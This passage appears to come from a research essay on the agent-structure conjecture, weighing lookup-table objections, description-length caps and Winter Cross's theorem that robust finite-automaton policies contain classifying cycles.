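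*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. McDermott (2013) raises a different objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn that program into a table without anyone having to think up the replies. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the program, and McDermott argues that we couldn't dismiss out of hand the possibility that it is intelligent.

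The counting player's table is a similar case. It contains no counter, but a counter produced every entry. To apply the conjecture, we would have to decide whether struct(π) covers only the policy as it runs or also the process that built it.

### A cap on description length

Altair's first remedy is the limit n on description length. Since a table grows exponentially with the number of decisions, any fixed limit eventually excludes it. McDermott notes that Dowe and Hájek proposed something similar for the Turing test in the late 1990s, requiring the program to be of reasonable size so that it had to compress its information about the world.

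The cap does not exclude lookup tables in short games. Suppose the counting player's program takes 1,000 bits and we set the cap at that length. A table for nine decisions takes only 511 bits, ignoring the small program that reads it, so it also qualifies. At ten decisions, the table takes 1,023 bits and exceeds the cap.

For longer games, a program within the cap has to treat many histories alike. The counting player, for example, ignores the order of results. The table has 524,288 rows for its last decision, but these give at most 1,540 different sets of counts. Its update rule is a short procedure for finding which set a history belongs to. In this sense learning reappears as compression of the table, even though learning is not part of the premise.

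Compression alone would also favour "always arm 1", which is shorter than any learner. We need the performance requirement to exclude that policy, and the cap to exclude the table. If the game is long enough, a policy that meets both requirements chooses its actions by a short rule that depends on the history and works in every environment of the class. Most people would call that rule a learning algorithm.

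This still doesn't establish all of Altair's conclusion. In the class that contains only the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits, the tally player's regret never exceeds 3, so its shortfall per round goes to zero. The player only keeps one number and checks whether it is negative. We can interpret that number as a belief about which bandit the player faces, but it is hard to identify any part of the check as a planning module. Altair could reply that the class is too small, like the mazes. A proof would then need to identify the classes in which no similar shortcut exists.

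Alex Flint raised a different difficulty in a comment on Wentworth's post. Suppose an agent repeatedly samples world models, scores how well each fits the data, and adjusts its plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, giving more weight to models with better scores. Flint argues that this agent would reach the same plan as one that first settled its beliefs and then planned, although it never stores a best model or a probability distribution over models.

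The cap on description length doesn't exclude Flint's agent, because the agent's program can be short. But the agent generally needs more computation. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient agents must separate modelling from planning. Showing this would require a limit on computing time as well as on description length.

A short program can also use a lot of memory once it starts. It might compute the best action for every history before the first round, store a million answers, and then only look them up during the game. This program is a compact planner by description length, even though it plays from a lookup table.

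Description length also depends on the programming language, as Hutter's prior weights did, so we have to fix the language before choosing the policy.

Block considered a similar amendment to the definition of intelligence, which would require a system to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes the main point, because it adds a condition on how the system produces its behaviour. The cap on program size also adds such a condition, so the conjecture no longer claims that behaviour alone implies agent structure. The capped version may be more useful, though, because we can measure the size of a real program.

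### Environments that outgrow the table

Altair's other remedy is to require success in more environments than the table has rows for. Winter Cross proved a result along these lines during a Dovetail fellowship, in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*.

The result uses a sequence of environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Each has finitely many states and contains the one before it. Each also comes with a finite set of goals. We can call a starting state together with a goal a "case". A policy's performance in Eₙ is

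perfₙ(π) = sum over all cases in Eₙ of the probability that π succeeds

A policy's *robustness* is how fast this sum grows with n. The least robust policies stop improving at some point, while the most robust improve as fast as the number of cases grows.

Cross defines a lookup-table policy as a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus one default action d for everything else. An input consists of the history and the goal, so it identifies the case the agent is in. A finite list can mention only finitely many cases, say C of them. In every other case, the policy takes the default action at every step. Therefore

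perfₙ(table) ≤ C + perfₙ(always d)

Since C doesn't grow with n, the table is no more robust than the *default policy* that always takes action d.

For example, let Eₙ be a corridor with rooms numbered 0 to n and a locked door in room 0. The agent can go left or try to open the door, and its only goal is to open it. There are n + 1 cases, one for each starting room. "Always open" succeeds only from room 0, and "always left" never succeeds. A table whose default is "left" needs one row for each starting room, to make the agent open the door when it gets there. With ten rows it succeeds in ten cases, however long the corridor is. The rule "open if you are at the door, otherwise go left" succeeds in all n + 1 cases.

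To draw a conclusion about internals, Cross assumes that each policy is a finite automaton. The automaton reads the goal and the history, encoded as a string of symbols, and the state in which it stops determines the action. If a policy is more robust than every default policy, it can't be a lookup-table policy, so there must be at least two actions that it gives in response to infinitely many strings each. For each such action, some of those strings have more symbols than the automaton has states, so the automaton repeats a state while reading them. It therefore contains a loop that it can follow any number of times before giving that action. Cross concludes that the automaton has at least two distinct "classifying" cycles.

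In the corridor, suppose each string ends in 1 if the agent is at the door and in 0 otherwise. The automaton then needs only two states. A run of 0s keeps it in the state for "left", and a run of 1s keeps it in the state for "open", so each state has its own loop.

The proof guarantees a cycle for each of two actions, but both may be the same cycle. Suppose that in the box with two buttons, each coin makes the other button the paying one, and the goals are to collect 1, 2, 3 and up to n coins. (Cross notes that the proof also works when the environment stays the same and only the number of goals grows.) Pressing the buttons in turn achieves every goal, while pressing one button forever yields at most one coin. With a suitable encoding, an automaton can alternate between the buttons by changing state at every symbol, so its single cycle passes through both states.

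### Why a loop is not learning

The corridor policy depends only on the latest observation, and the box policy uses no observations. Both succeed in every case, so they are as robust as possible, but neither learns anything.

The loops also operate within a single decision. Each time the agent acts, the automaton restarts from its initial state and rereads the whole encoded history. The loops let it read a long string, but they don't update knowledge, because no state carries over to the next decision.

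If each step added its symbols to the end of the string, the automaton could continue from where it had stopped. Its states would then be agent states in the usual sense, and the limits on bandit players with finite memory would apply. But Cross requires only that different inputs have different encodings. An encoding could therefore begin each string with the best action, and the automaton would only have to copy it.

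The comparison with default policies also misses some good learners. Suppose each case has one correct choice, "left" in half the cases and "right" in the other half. A perfect policy succeeds twice as often as "always left", but their success counts grow at the same asymptotic rate. By Cross's measure, the perfect policy is therefore no more robust, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Cross presents the result as a starting point and says a loop is far from enough to make a policy an agent. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack as additional memory. Suggestions for further work include extending the result to Turing machines and adding assumptions about the environment that might force a policy to contain a world model or a search process.

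No finite set of tests can establish robustness in this sense, because for every finite environment some lookup table comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. Block faced a related objection, that the conversation machine works only because the test has a fixed length, and answered that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. To apply Cross's theorem to a real system, we would need some reason to believe that the system would also succeed in environments we haven't tried.

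### Would it help to assume that the agent learns?

We could change the premise to require that the policy learns to do well across the class. If this describes only the policy's behaviour, it excludes no additional tables. The million-row table made from the counting player improves during a game exactly as the counting player does.

If "learns" describes a system's internals, the definition has to specify which ones. Requiring a state that changes with each observation is too weak, because the program that reads the table has such a state. Requiring a state that represents the environment and updates roughly by Bayes' rule would exclude the table, but it would also assume part of what the theorem is supposed to prove, which is that the system has a world model that starts out uninformed and updates.

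The best argument against including "learns" is that the remedies already provide what it would add. Success across a suitable class makes the policy depend on its history, and the cap makes that dependence follow a short rule. Adding "learns" wouldn't supply the missing planner either, since the tally player learns by any everyday standard. In Cross's theorem, the word would exclude the corridor policy, but the proof would still establish only loops.

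Dovetail's pages support leaving learning out. *World model* says many of the desired results should follow if the agent has a reasonable world model, whether it started with one or learned it by some unspecified process. *Ideal agent* likewise doesn't require an ideal agent to learn its model optimally, and contrasts this with AIXI, whose definition includes optimal learning. However, when one policy has to succeed in a whole class, the model it starts with must be a model of the class.

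The best argument for mentioning learning is about how people obtain policies. Wentworth wants to conclude that a competent system very probably has agent structure. Such a probability requires a distribution over competent systems, which a training process supplies. Altair hopes that work on the problem will replace informal "counting arguments", which compare how many models of different kinds would do equally well in training. For that purpose, it matters whether an engineer wrote the policy or a particular algorithm found it.

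Limited training data can also rule out a lookup table. *World model* points out that an agent must be able to learn its model from limited data in limited time. Suppose we train a policy on 1,000 games of 20 decisions each. The games reach at most 1,000 of the 524,288 rows for the last decision. If the policy does well at the last decision in new games, and a few common histories don't account for most of those games, it can't have learned each row separately. It must have used what happened after some histories to choose actions after others.

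As with the robot whose engineer typed in how often its wheels slip, this argument needs a premise about the untrained policy, because that policy could already contain the finished table. A theorem that relies on training therefore needs a premise that states how much data the policy received and what it contained before training.
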